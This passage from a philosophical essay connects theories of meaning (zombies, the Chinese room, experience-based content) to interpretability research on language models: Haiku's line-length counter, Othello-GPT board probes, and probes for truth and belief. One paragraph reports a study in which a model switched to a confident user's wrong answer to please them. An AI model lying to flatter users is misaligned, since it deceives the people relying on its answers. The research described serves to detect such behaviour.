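Yudkowsky's main objection was that if experience has no effects, as epiphenomenalists hold, then it plays no part in making a philosopher say "I have experiences that don't affect what I say". A zombie would utter the same sentence for the same reasons. The brain that composed the sentence could use only what affected its neurons, so Yudkowsky concluded that the brain was talking nonsense. He allowed that a second mind, made of shadowy particles, might observe the brain without influencing it, but that mind's thoughts could never affect what a philosopher writes.

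We can put this in terms of probability. Let B be the state of someone's brain, E the experience that goes with it, and S what the person says. If B causes both E and S, and E causes nothing, then

P(S | B, E) = P(S | B).

Once we know the state of the brain, learning about the experience doesn't help us predict the words. Yudkowsky added that the match between words and experience would break a standard rule of causal modelling, which requires a causal explanation for any correlation. But a common cause satisfies that rule, as when falling air pressure both lowers a barometer reading and brings rain. A common cause doesn't explain, though, why the laws that produce experiences happen to make the brain's talk about them true.

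Helen Yetter-Chappell (2022), in *Dualism all the way down*, gives a version of the objection that is about knowledge. Suppose a woman scratches a mosquito bite and says "Itchiness feels like this". Her zombie twin says the same, because the same things happen in its brain. The twin's belief is false and unjustified. If the woman's belief comes from the same mechanism, it is unjustified too. But she surely knows how her itch feels, so epiphenomenalism must be false.

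Yetter-Chappell replies that the twin doesn't share the woman's belief. Just as someone who has forgotten a song's name can think about the song by humming it, the woman thinks about the itch by using the itch itself, which is part of her thought. The twin has no itch to use. The philosopher Robert Kirk doubted that inert experiences could play this role. He imagined that our brains also produce tiny electrical currents that mirror their activity but affect nothing. We would know nothing about these currents, so he saw no reason why we should know about equally inert experiences. Yetter-Chappell answers that, unlike the currents, a person's experiences are part of the person.

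Her reply makes epiphenomenalism more coherent, but it covers only beliefs about experience. It gives no reason to deny that the zombie believes a mosquito has bitten it. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom she quotes, thinks a zombie clearly can't share our beliefs about experience, but he says only that one might plausibly deny that it has any beliefs.

Her reply also doesn't explain the spoken words. In *Zombie Rationality*, Chappell accepts that they have a purely physical explanation, but argues that the person's rationality matters, not the brain's. Suppose there are ten physically identical worlds, and only one contains experience. In all ten, people say "I am conscious", but the z-belief behind these words is true in only one. On Chappell's view, only people in the conscious world have real beliefs, and their belief that they are conscious is true. He calls a brain defective if it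 concludes from the one-in-ten odds that it probably belongs to a zombie, because it would make a conscious person wrong.

Chappell also answered Yudkowsky more directly, saying that meaning isn't a thing in the way that atoms and experiences are, so a causal test doesn't apply to it. This is plausible for meaning itself. A thought's meaning needn't be an extra force acting on the brain, just as the illegality of a chess move isn't an extra force acting on the piece. But Chappell makes meaning depend on experience, and he lists experiences with atoms as things to which the test does apply. So Yudkowsky can still ask how experience is connected to anything Chappell wrote.

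Yudkowsky's argument is also limited, because it counts only against the view that experience has no physical effects. If experience is a physical process in the brain, or a non-physical one that acts on the brain, it could help to move the lips. Someone who thinks this could still hold that meaning requires experience. They couldn't use zombies to prove it, since on their view removing experience would change something physical. But they could apply it to the sheep agent, which isn't a duplicate of anyone.

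### The Chinese room

Searle needed neither zombies nor epiphenomenalism for his Chinese room argument. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass others back. Unknown to him, they are asking questions about a story, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning:

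1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anyone who runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run it without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, running the program isn't enough.

A common reply is that Searle is one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole and Ned Block both compare the result to multiple personality. Cole points out that if someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers wouldn't be about Searle. So Searle's failure to understand doesn't show that nobody understands.

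### Putting the man in the robot

The sheep agent differs from the Chinese room because its count changes in response to sheep and causes it to go looking for them. Searle's example could be changed in a similar way by putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that it could learn what hamburgers are by seeing and handling them, as a child does. Many people have supported versions of this robot reply, including Jerry Fodor, Daniel Dennett and Margaret Boden.

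Searle noted that anyone who gives this reply already concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough, since the reply adds causal relations with the outside world. He thought the addition made no difference. He imagined himself inside the robot, still following rules for Chinese symbols. Some of the symbols now come from a camera, and some of those he passes out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. He doesn't see what is in front of the camera, and he doesn't intend to walk anywhere. Searle concluded that the robot has no thoughts and simply moves about because of its wiring and program.

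We can do the same to the sheep agent by putting a man in a windowless cabin with a tray and some tokens. When a red light flashes, he adds a token to the tray, and when a green light flashes, he takes one away. If any tokens are on the tray when a bell rings, he holds down a lever until the tray is empty. The man has never heard of the sheep, but the red light flashes when a sheep leaves, the green light flashes when one returns, the bell rings at dusk, and the lever drives the search.

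The man learns nothing about sheep from the three tokens on the tray, but the robot reply doesn't require him to. On Yudkowsky's account, the count is about sheep because of what changes it and what it is used for, and both are the same whether or not the man knows about them. His ignorance seems no more relevant than that of a single neuron in a shepherd's brain.

Searle said that the larger system of man and robot doesn't understand either, for the reasons he had already given. But his main reason was that he could take the whole system into his head, and he can't do that with a camera and legs. If the man in the cabin did the work of the gate and the search himself, he would stand at the gate and walk the hill, and would soon learn what the tokens were for. If he still worked only from flashing lights, part of the system would be outside him. Either way, we can't infer from his ignorance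 that the whole system lacks understanding.

Searle gave a further reason when discussing a robot that behaves just like a person and has a computer modelled on a human brain. He agreed that it would be rational to credit the robot with a mind if we knew nothing more about it. But he argued that if we learned its behaviour came from a man following rules for meaningless symbols, we would no longer need to credit it with a mind, because we could explain the behaviour without one. This reasoning would also count against human minds. A complete account of a shepherd's neurons might explain every movement the shepherd makes without mentioning thoughts, yet Searle wouldn't conclude that the shepherd has none.

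Fodor agreed with Searle that running a program isn't enough for thought, but he held that the robot example shows only that a causal link passing through a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link. He may be right, but then we need an account of the right kind of link, and theories of content disagree about what that is even for the toad.

The argument does succeed against the view that rules alone determine what symbols mean. The lights, tokens and lever could be launching a lifeboat, and nothing in the cabin would be different. Yudkowsky can agree, since he bases meaning on the connection with the sheep. Searle also wanted the symbols to mean something to whoever or whatever is using them. This is close to Chappell's demand, but the two would disagree about zombies. Searle thought that the brain's causal powers produce thought, and that exactly duplicating the causes would duplicate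 the effects. An atom-for-atom copy of a person would therefore have thoughts.

### Experience as the source of content

Some philosophers go further and argue that all content ultimately comes from experience. Horgan and Tienson describe a kind of directedness that is built into experience and depends on the outside world at most for its causes. They conclude that causal, teleological and other theories that base all content on connections with the world are "deeply mistaken".

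Supporters of this approach disagree about which experiences matter. David Pitt argues that every conscious thought has a distinctive feel that constitutes its content. Otherwise, he says, we couldn't tell just by introspection which thought we were having. Adam Pautz relies more on the senses. He holds that experiences of things like colour and shape have content in their own right, and that a person's beliefs are the ones that make the person most rational, given those experiences. Galen Strawson stresses what a conscious thinker takes a thought to be about. A thought about the sun has many causes, but the thinker takes it to be about the sun itself, and Strawson thinks this determines what the thought is about.

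The best argument for the approach comes from indeterminacy. A shepherd can rule out sheep noses by thinking about a two-headed sheep, but other alternatives are harder to exclude. Quine pointed out that wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, meaning parts still joined to a living rabbit. The same is true of sheep. If we also reinterpret the shepherd's words for counting and sameness, we can fit everything the shepherd says and does to either subject. The argument is then:

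1. The physical and functional facts leave open whether the shepherd is thinking about sheep or undetached sheep parts.
2. The shepherd is definitely thinking about sheep.
3. So some further fact settles the matter.
4. The best candidate is what the thought is like for the shepherd.

Quine would reject the second premise, and so would Dennett, who denies that there are deeper facts about what we mean. Many people will find the premise more certain than any theory that conflicts with it. The fourth premise is weaker. A sheep looks exactly like a set of joined-up sheep parts, so sensory experience doesn't distinguish them. Pautz would need something else, such as a general preference for interpretations that mention sheep over ones that mention undetached parts, and a functionalist could use that preference too. Pitt can say that the two thoughts feel different. But we can then ask why one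 feeling is about sheep and the other about parts, just as Mark asked what made the shepherd's pebbles special. If Pitt answers that the first feeling is about sheep by its nature, he hasn't explained why the thought has that definite content.

### What the sleeping shepherd believes

A shepherd in dreamless sleep still believes that three sheep are out. If content comes from experience, it is hard to see how this belief can have any. Strawson answers that, strictly speaking, it has none, and that the sleeping shepherd is only disposed to have conscious thoughts with content, much as a disc on a shelf makes no music until someone plays it. But the belief may also guide the shepherd without any conscious thought. A shepherd who is busy talking might leave the gate unlatched for the missing sheep, and we would normally explain this by what the shepherd believes.

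Declan Smithies, in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, treats beliefs as dispositions to make conscious judgments, so the sleeping shepherd keeps the belief. On this view, zombies have no beliefs, however they behave. But creatures that can't act may have beliefs, like Strawson's imaginary Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. The bare sheep agent is the opposite case, because it acts but never makes conscious judgments.

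Smithies discusses an academic who sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as domestic ones, but votes on a hiring committee as if they were worse. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke concluded that she really believes they are worse. Smithies answers that she may have inconsistent beliefs and judge differently in other settings, such as the local tavern. If no setting would lead her to judge that foreign degrees are worse, then she doesn't believe it, and the fault lies in her behaviour. This view is consistent, but it means that her belief can influence her votes less than a prejudice that doesn't count as a belief.

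A disposition to cause a conscious judgment is also not enough to make a state a belief. Suppose we connect the sheep agent's counter to a display, and the shepherd reads it and judges that three sheep are out. The state n = 3 is now disposed to cause that judgment, but this doesn't give the agent a belief. Smithies can require the judgment to occur in the same mind as the belief. He would then need to explain what makes a state part of a mind without assuming that the state is a belief.

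Other states, like the stored rule of grammar Stich described, never lead to a conscious judgment. Smithies thinks there are good empirical reasons not to tie all intentionality to consciousness. Instead, he ties belief to consciousness through rationality. On this view, n = 3 could represent three sheep without being a belief, so the agent could be wrong about the flock but not irrational.

On the opposing view, which Smithies describes as perhaps the dominant one, a state's causal role makes it a belief, and belief has no special connection with experience. Ned Block's example is Commander Data, an android who works like us at the level of everyday psychology but has a silicon brain. Block thinks we have no idea how to find out whether Data is conscious, but he would still say that Data has beliefs. Someone who agrees could add that we can tell good reasoning from bad in zombies too. If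 one zombie lawyer relied on the evidence and another ignored it, we could usefully call the second one irrational without knowing whether either felt anything.

### Where evidence could help

Psychologists can test some of the claims in this dispute. They can compare how well people with and without mental imagery understand descriptions of scenes, and study how much people do with information they aren't aware of having. In blindsight, for example, people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but guess better than chance about what is there. If people could use such information only for guesses and simple responses, never for planning or drawing conclusions, that would be some evidence that human beliefs depend on consciousness. If they could reason with it freely, the case for that dependence would be weaker. But such experiments would show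 how humans work, and the sheep agent might do the same things by other means.

Searle regarded it as an empirical question whether something with a different chemistry, such as a Martian, could have thoughts. He compared it to asking whether photosynthesis can happen without chlorophyll. But we can check for photosynthesis by measuring the sugar and oxygen it produces, whereas Searle didn't accept behaviour as proof of thought and didn't say what to measure instead.

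No experiment could distinguish a zombie from a person, because they are physically the same by definition. For any observation D of the body or brain,

P(D | zombie) / P(D | person) = 1,

so D can't make either hypothesis more likely than it was before. Chappell would say that he knows from his own experience that he isn't a zombie. That may settle his own case, but it doesn't tell him whether a being without experience could think about sheep.

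The dispute about the agent's count is similar. We can find out what changes n and what n does, and we might one day have a good theory of which machines feel anything. But Chappell and Yudkowsky could agree on all of this, including that the agent feels nothing, and still disagree about whether its count means that three sheep are out. They would have to settle that by arguing about what meaning is for, as Smithies does when he asks what makes a belief rational.

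## A character counter inside a language model

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a character counter found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older language model from Anthropic. The counter formed during training, and nobody wrote its rule. It tracks how many characters the current line of text contains, and the model uses it to decide when to start a new line. Researchers can read and change every number inside such a network, so they can test what the counter tracks and what the model does with it.

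### Why a language model needs to count characters

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token reaches the model as an arbitrary number that doesn't show how many letters the token has. During training, the model predicts the next token, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's connections to make the right token more likely. Some of the training text has lines of limited width, such as source code, old emails and court rulings. To predict this text well, the model has to predict where the lines break.

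In the main example, a line can hold 50 characters, and the last line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters. The next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. Since

42 + 10 = 52 > 50,

the word doesn't fit, and Haiku correctly predicts a line break. If the text asks for element 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

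The text doesn't state the maximum line width, so the model has to work it out from earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

### How the model builds the count

For each token, Haiku builds up a long list of numbers, called activations, over a series of layers. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. A head attends to a token to the extent that it uses information from that token.

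Five heads in the first layer do much of the counting. At the start of a line, each attends only to the previous line break. After a few tokens, it begins to spread its attention over recent tokens, so the share still on the line break shows roughly how many tokens the line contains so far. The head converts this into characters at about four per token, then adjusts for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. One head attends to the line break for about four tokens and favours counts from 5 to 20 during that time. Once it stops attending to the break, it favours a count of about 40, or higher if the recent tokens are long.

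The heads switch over at different points, so their combined output is more precise than the output of any single head. Gurnee and colleagues found that the five heads together account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and adding heads from the second layer raises this to 97%. The sheep agent stores one number and adds to it, but Haiku makes a new estimate at every token.

### A count laid out along a curve

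Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the count with ten patterns of activity, each strongest over a certain range of counts, rather than with a single quantity that grows along the line. One pattern covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another roughly 45 to 65, so a count of 50 activates both. The ranges get wider as the counts get higher. They compare these patterns to place cells in mice, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot.

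They also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, something like a helix, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between them. A curve that winds through several dimensions can keep 150 counts far enough apart to distinguish in less space than a straight line, which would have to be very long. The model also rotates the curve to compare the count with the text's line width.

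At each line break, the model has a similar estimate of the width of the line that just ended. Some attention heads rotate the curve of counts against the curve of widths, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads attend strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full.

A simplified version with a circle shows why this works. Suppose that each count c is at angle cθ on the circle and each width k is at angle kθ. If a head turns the counts forward by r steps, the match between a count and a width is

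cos((k − c − r)θ),

which is greatest when exactly r characters are left. Only the difference k − c matters, so the same head works for lines of any width. But one head isn't enough. If r is 11, the match is cos 6θ both when 5 characters are left and when 17 are. One of Haiku's heads does in fact respond almost identically in those two cases. The model solves the problem by combining several heads with different offsets.

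In later layers, the model combines the number of characters left with the length of the word it is about to predict. It represents these two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

### Three conditions for representing something

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that activity in a network represents a property of its input:

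- information: the activity carries information about the property;
- use: the system uses that information to perform its task;
- misrepresentation: the activity could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding draws the conditions from existing theories of representation and offers them as building blocks, not as a complete theory. Her main contribution is an experimental test for each condition.

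Researchers test for information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. As with the sheep agent's counter, the information is the amount of uncertainty that the activations remove. A probe's average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains. With 150 equally likely counts, for example, the uncertainty starts at about 7.2 bits, so if a probe's loss is 4 bits, the activations must carry at least 3.2 bits about the count. Haiku's activations clearly carry information about the count, since even a probe limited to a single straight line accounts for 98.5% of the count's variation.

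That result also shows the limits of probes, because Haiku's count doesn't lie along a straight line. Researchers choose a quantity and train a probe to detect it, so the probe's success shows that the information is available, but not that anything in the network uses it. A good enough probe could also estimate how many sheep have passed through a gate from the wear on its hinge. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking with probes and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately.

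To test whether a model uses information, Harding asks researchers to remove it, leave everything else as it was, and see whether performance gets worse in the expected way. Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that hold the count and, for comparison, the same number of random dimensions. Removing the count seriously hurt performance only where the next token was a line break. This is the expected effect, and it suggests that the removal left most other information intact.

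They also edited the count. At the end of the aluminum example, they subtracted the average activity for the true count and added the average for another count, c:

new activity = old activity − average for 42 + average for c.

If c is 20, for example, there should seem to be 30 characters left, so "aluminum" should fit. Changing the activity in just the six dimensions of the curve changed whether Haiku broke the line. This is better evidence than the removal because it shows that the model responds to the particular count, not just to whether a count is present.

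### Text that throws the count off

The edited count is false, and the rest of the model uses it, so the state can be wrong in the way Harding's third condition requires. But researchers introduced that error. A more natural one comes from the string "@@", which appears in records of changes to code. There, it can make sense to start counting from "@@" instead of from the line break, and some of Haiku's counting heads do attend to it.

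Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and Haiku, which had originally given a new line a probability of 0.79, no longer predicted one. The researchers then tried 180 pairs of characters. With most of them, a line break remained the most likely prediction. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly came from code, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to change the prediction more.

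Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting the information and seeing whether performance improves. Here, the test would be to restore the count of 42 after inserting "@@" and see whether the line break returned. If it didn't, the width might be wrong instead, since the affected heads normally connect one line break with the one before.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's third condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success. Suppose that a model overestimates both the count and the width by five. It will still find the right number of characters left:

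(50 + 5) − (42 + 5) = 8.

If we correct only the count, the model will find 13 characters left, and "aluminum" will wrongly seem to fit. Correcting the wrong count therefore makes the output worse. Harding could answer that the count wasn't wrong relative to this task, because her conditions always apply relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes explanations less general. It seems simpler to accept that improvement after a correction is good evidence of an error, but that a state can be wrong even if correcting it doesn't improve the output.

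### Othello-GPT

The best-known earlier experiment of this kind used the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which flips the trapped discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares, never the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before.

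Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. In one of the later layers, the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Similar probes on an untrained network, whose connections were still random, were wrong about 26% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty". The untrained network can hardly have been using the board to find legal moves, since it almost never found one. But even a random network preserves some information about past moves, and a probe can use it to partly reconstruct the board.

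To find out whether the trained network used the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 positions from legal play, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked just as well in 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, so the network wasn't relying only on memorized positions.

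The edit had to cover several layers because later layers partly restored the original disc, using information the edit hadn't touched. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares a transformer's activations to scratch paper that many layers read and write on. Researchers may therefore be able to read a board from one layer but need to change several to control what the network does.

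The kind of probe needed also depends on how researchers describe the board. Li and colleagues needed probes that were small neural networks. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that simpler, linear probes work if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black or white.

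### How complete these internal models are

Later work confirmed that such networks represent the board, but found that they represent and use some parts of it better than others. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that the models had learned similar features of the board. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching these features to the board without labelled examples.

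*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines what a trained model relies on when it learns a new task. The researchers gave models a few examples of new tasks whose answers depended only on the state of the board. A model that relied on the board should treat two games alike if they led to the same position, and should usually distinguish different positions. The Othello models tended to treat different positions alike when they allowed the same next moves. The researchers found a similar problem in a model that accurately predicted the paths of planets. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity.

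These results are compatible with the editing experiments. Changing one disc in the network's activations changes its moves correctly even on impossible boards, which is hard to explain unless the moves depend on the discs. But a network can use the discs to find the next move without relying on them for other tasks. Vafa and colleagues also point out that if a probe can read several descriptions of the game from the same activations, it can't show which one the network uses.

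Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why the board is patchy. At any point in a game, some squares make no difference to which moves are legal next. Probes read these squares less accurately than the others, and the gap grows in deeper layers. Rofin and colleagues distinguish three ways in which training can produce a feature at a given point in a sequence:

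- the feature helps to predict the next token;
- it helps to predict later tokens, which can draw on it through attention;
- it is useful at other points, and the same connections do the work at every point.

They retrained Othello-GPT from the same starting point and measured how much each of these contributed. For squares that didn't affect the next move, the first contribution was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two were positive. So the network also learns these squares, but less well.

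The sheep agent goes out to search whether its count is 3 or 2. The difference affects what it does only later, when two sheep have come in and it must either stop or go on. Similarly, Haiku rarely needs a character count ten characters into a line of 50, because few words are long enough to overrun the line. It may have a count anyway because the same heads work at every point in the line.

Other evidence suggests that a network can use much the same board for two games with different rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on both ordinary Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear instead of flipping. When they edited the board for the variant using probes trained on ordinary Othello, the predicted moves changed almost as accurately as with probes trained on the variant itself.

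Researchers have studied line counters less in other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the line-breaking task to models that anyone can download, and found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts the breaks. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares several ways of training a model to break lines. The average error was 4.6 characters after training on the task itself, 7.3 after training that aimed to arrange the count along an ideal helix, and 7.9 after training based on a probe for the count. A tidy or easily read count is evidently not enough for good line breaks, because the rest of the model also has to use it well.

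### The line counter and the sheep agent

| | Sheep agent | Haiku's line counter |
|---|---|---|
| What it tracks | Sheep outside | Characters in the current line |
| What changes it | Sheep pushing through the gate | Tokens since the last line break, and their lengths |
| How it works | Updates one stored number | Makes a new estimate at each token |
| What the count is compared with | Zero | The width of earlier lines |
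| What it is for | Bringing the sheep home | Predicting line breaks |
| Where that purpose comes from | A designer, or selection among copied agents | Training |
| Example of an error | n = 1 when all the sheep are home | Any count other than 42 after "called" |
| What ends the error | Someone resets the counter | The next line break starts a new count |

The entries for the sheep agent assume that its count is about sheep, and those for Haiku assume that its count is about characters. Both assumptions are open to the objections that arose for the toad. The heads adjust Haiku's count for longer and shorter tokens, so it isn't simply a count of tokens. But it might be about the width of the line on the page. In a typewriter font, every character is equally wide, so a count of characters gives the width. In a font where "m" is wider than "i", lines with the same number of characters can differ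 in width. Gurnee and colleagues mention that a model could even infer that a document had used such a font and measure its lines in pixels.

Training resembles selection in the respect that matters to teleosemantics, since Haiku has the counter because counting helped earlier versions of the network to predict text. But unlike selection, which copies some agents and scraps others, training gradually alters a single network. Harding adds that developers usually train a model in several stages with different goals, so it can be unclear which stage gives a state its function. Researchers can, however, repeat a network's training and measure what produced a feature, as Rofin and colleagues did, which nobody can do with the ancestors of toads. Such measurements still couldn't show whether training favoured counting characters or measuring width if the two always agreed in the training text.

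The line counter's purpose is also less direct than "keep lines short". Training rewarded Haiku for predicting what writers had done. If a paragraph ends after 30 characters, Haiku may fail to predict the line break even though its count is right. A wrong count can also lead to a correct prediction. Suppose the count after "called" is 47 instead of 42, leaving three characters instead of eight. "Aluminum" doesn't fit in either case, so the prediction is still correct. But "tin", which takes four characters with its space, would wrongly seem too long. We therefore can't identify errors in the count just by looking for errors in the output.

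Whether "@@" makes the count wrong depends on the theory of content, as with the toad that snaps at cardboard. On Millikan's theory, the count is about the number of characters since the line began, because successful line breaks in ordinary prose depended on that number. A count that starts from "@@" is therefore false. On a theory like Neander's, the heads could have the function of responding to whatever marks the start of a line in the training text, including "@@", in which case they have responded correctly to a misleading text. Harding notes that supporters of such theories usually deny that an uncooperative environment causes misrepresentation.

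Unlike the bare agent's count, the line counter seems to have more than one use, which is one of the proposed requirements for belief. Gurnee and colleagues also asked Haiku which of two pieces of text was shorter. Inserting "@@" into one changed the answer, and Haiku seemed to judge that text by what came after the "@@". This suggests that the same heads help Haiku break lines and answer questions about length.

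## Belief and understanding in language models

The character counter in Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks one feature of the text the model is processing, whereas a belief that Paris is in France would be about the world and could affect what a model writes about trains, wine or the Olympics. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) suggest looking for beliefs inside the model, as a state that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely to be true, and that helps determine what the model writes.

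Researchers had practical reasons to look for beliefs inside language models. We can find out which of two claims a person thinks is likelier by offering a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is true. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can read and change its activations, which they can't do with a person.

### Four standards

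Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to some degree:

- accuracy: the state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer;
- coherence: the state is logically consistent, covers combinations such as "A and B", and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning;
- uniformity: the same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers;
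- use: the model relies on the state, in the way a believer relies on a belief, to produce its output.

Accuracy and use roughly match two of Harding's conditions, information and use. Coherence and uniformity are additions to Harding's conditions, because a belief has to fit with other beliefs in a way that a character count doesn't.

A state can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose a state in some model registers only whether a city and a country usually go together, and we read it as a marker of truth.

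| Sentence | Is it true? | Do the city and country go together? | Is the marker right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No | No |

The marker is perfectly accurate on sentences without "not", but it fails coherence, which requires the probabilities of a sentence and its negation to add up to 1. It might give 0.95 to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", a total of 1.9.

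A state that marks what is true in a novel could treat every sentence and its negation consistently and still be wrong about Paris, if the novel puts Paris in Japan. Other states can meet the standard of use without being beliefs. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four standards to states that represent emotions and finds that the evidence is strongest for use. Accuracy doesn't apply, because there is no fact that such a state gets right or wrong.

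The sheep-counting agent uses its count, and if the count is about sheep, it is usually accurate. But the agent has nothing corresponding to "not" or "and", so the count falls well short of coherence. The count covers only one topic, so uniformity hardly applies.

Uniformity is also the most debatable standard. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly because researchers couldn't easily find or use a marker that differed for every subject. Someone could object that what a model believes shouldn't depend on how good the researchers' tools are. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, though no single state would mark sentences as true.

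### The search for a marker of truth

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to classify sentences as true or false from a language model's activations. Their dataset included sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but not negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. Collin Burns and colleagues had tried a method based on coherence. Without labels for which sentences were true, it searched for a state that took opposite values for a sentence and its negation. This method was also fragile, because many properties besides truth fit that pattern, such as whether most Westerners believe the sentence.

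*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that such failures depend more on the model than on the probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the failures also depend on the layer. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true sentence above a random false one, a measure called AUROC. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false sentence above every true one. In a 32-layer version of Meta's Llama model, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" scored almost 1 on similar sentences from the fourth layer onwards. On negated sentences, the same probes scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10 but did well in the middle layers.

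A little arithmetic shows what was happening. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a sentence without "not" and −1 for a sentence with it. The early probes mostly read the product t × p. For "Paris is not in Japan", this is

1 × (−1) = −1,

the same as for a false sentence without "not". The product is 1 whenever the city and country go together, so these probes had found something very like the marker in the table. By the middle layers, the model's activations mainly reflect t itself. The early failures therefore don't show that models lack a marker of truth, only that researchers can mistake something else for one.

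Poulis and colleagues also found a limit that changing layers doesn't remove. Their harder sentences included "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. So the activations carry information about whether the longer sentences are true, but in a different form, which counts against uniformity. The largest model they tested had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

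Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama using five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind scored above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 at detecting lies the model told to please a user. To collect these lies, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and had already chosen an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Some of these switches may not have been lies, though, because the supposed expert may have changed the model's mind. In that case, a marker of belief should mark the new answer as true.

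A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on all of them, so a general marker does seem to exist, but it is less clear that models use it. In a smaller Llama model, Ying and colleagues changed the activations along various directions and measured how strongly the model preferred correct answers to wrong ones. Changes along most subject-specific directions slightly strengthened this preference, while changes along the general direction slightly weakened it. The test covered only factual questions, but it gives less evidence that the model uses the general marker than that it uses the subject-specific ones, even though the general marker best meets the standard of uniformity.

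Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to detect whether a model's own answers were right. Earlier probes could rely on clues such as an answer's length. To prevent this, the researchers added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether the added word was appropriate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so length did not help. The probes, trained on trivia questions for three small models, scored 0.68 to 0.74 on one unfamiliar set of questions and 0.57 to 0.68 on another. Probes that could combine activations in more complicated ways usually scored higher than those that read a single direction.

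These scores are modest, but even a perfect probe for correctness would not be a probe for belief. If a model believes a wrong answer, a belief probe should classify that answer as true, while a correctness probe should classify it as false. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know that a model believes something false, and one way is to try to give the model a false belief.

### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F

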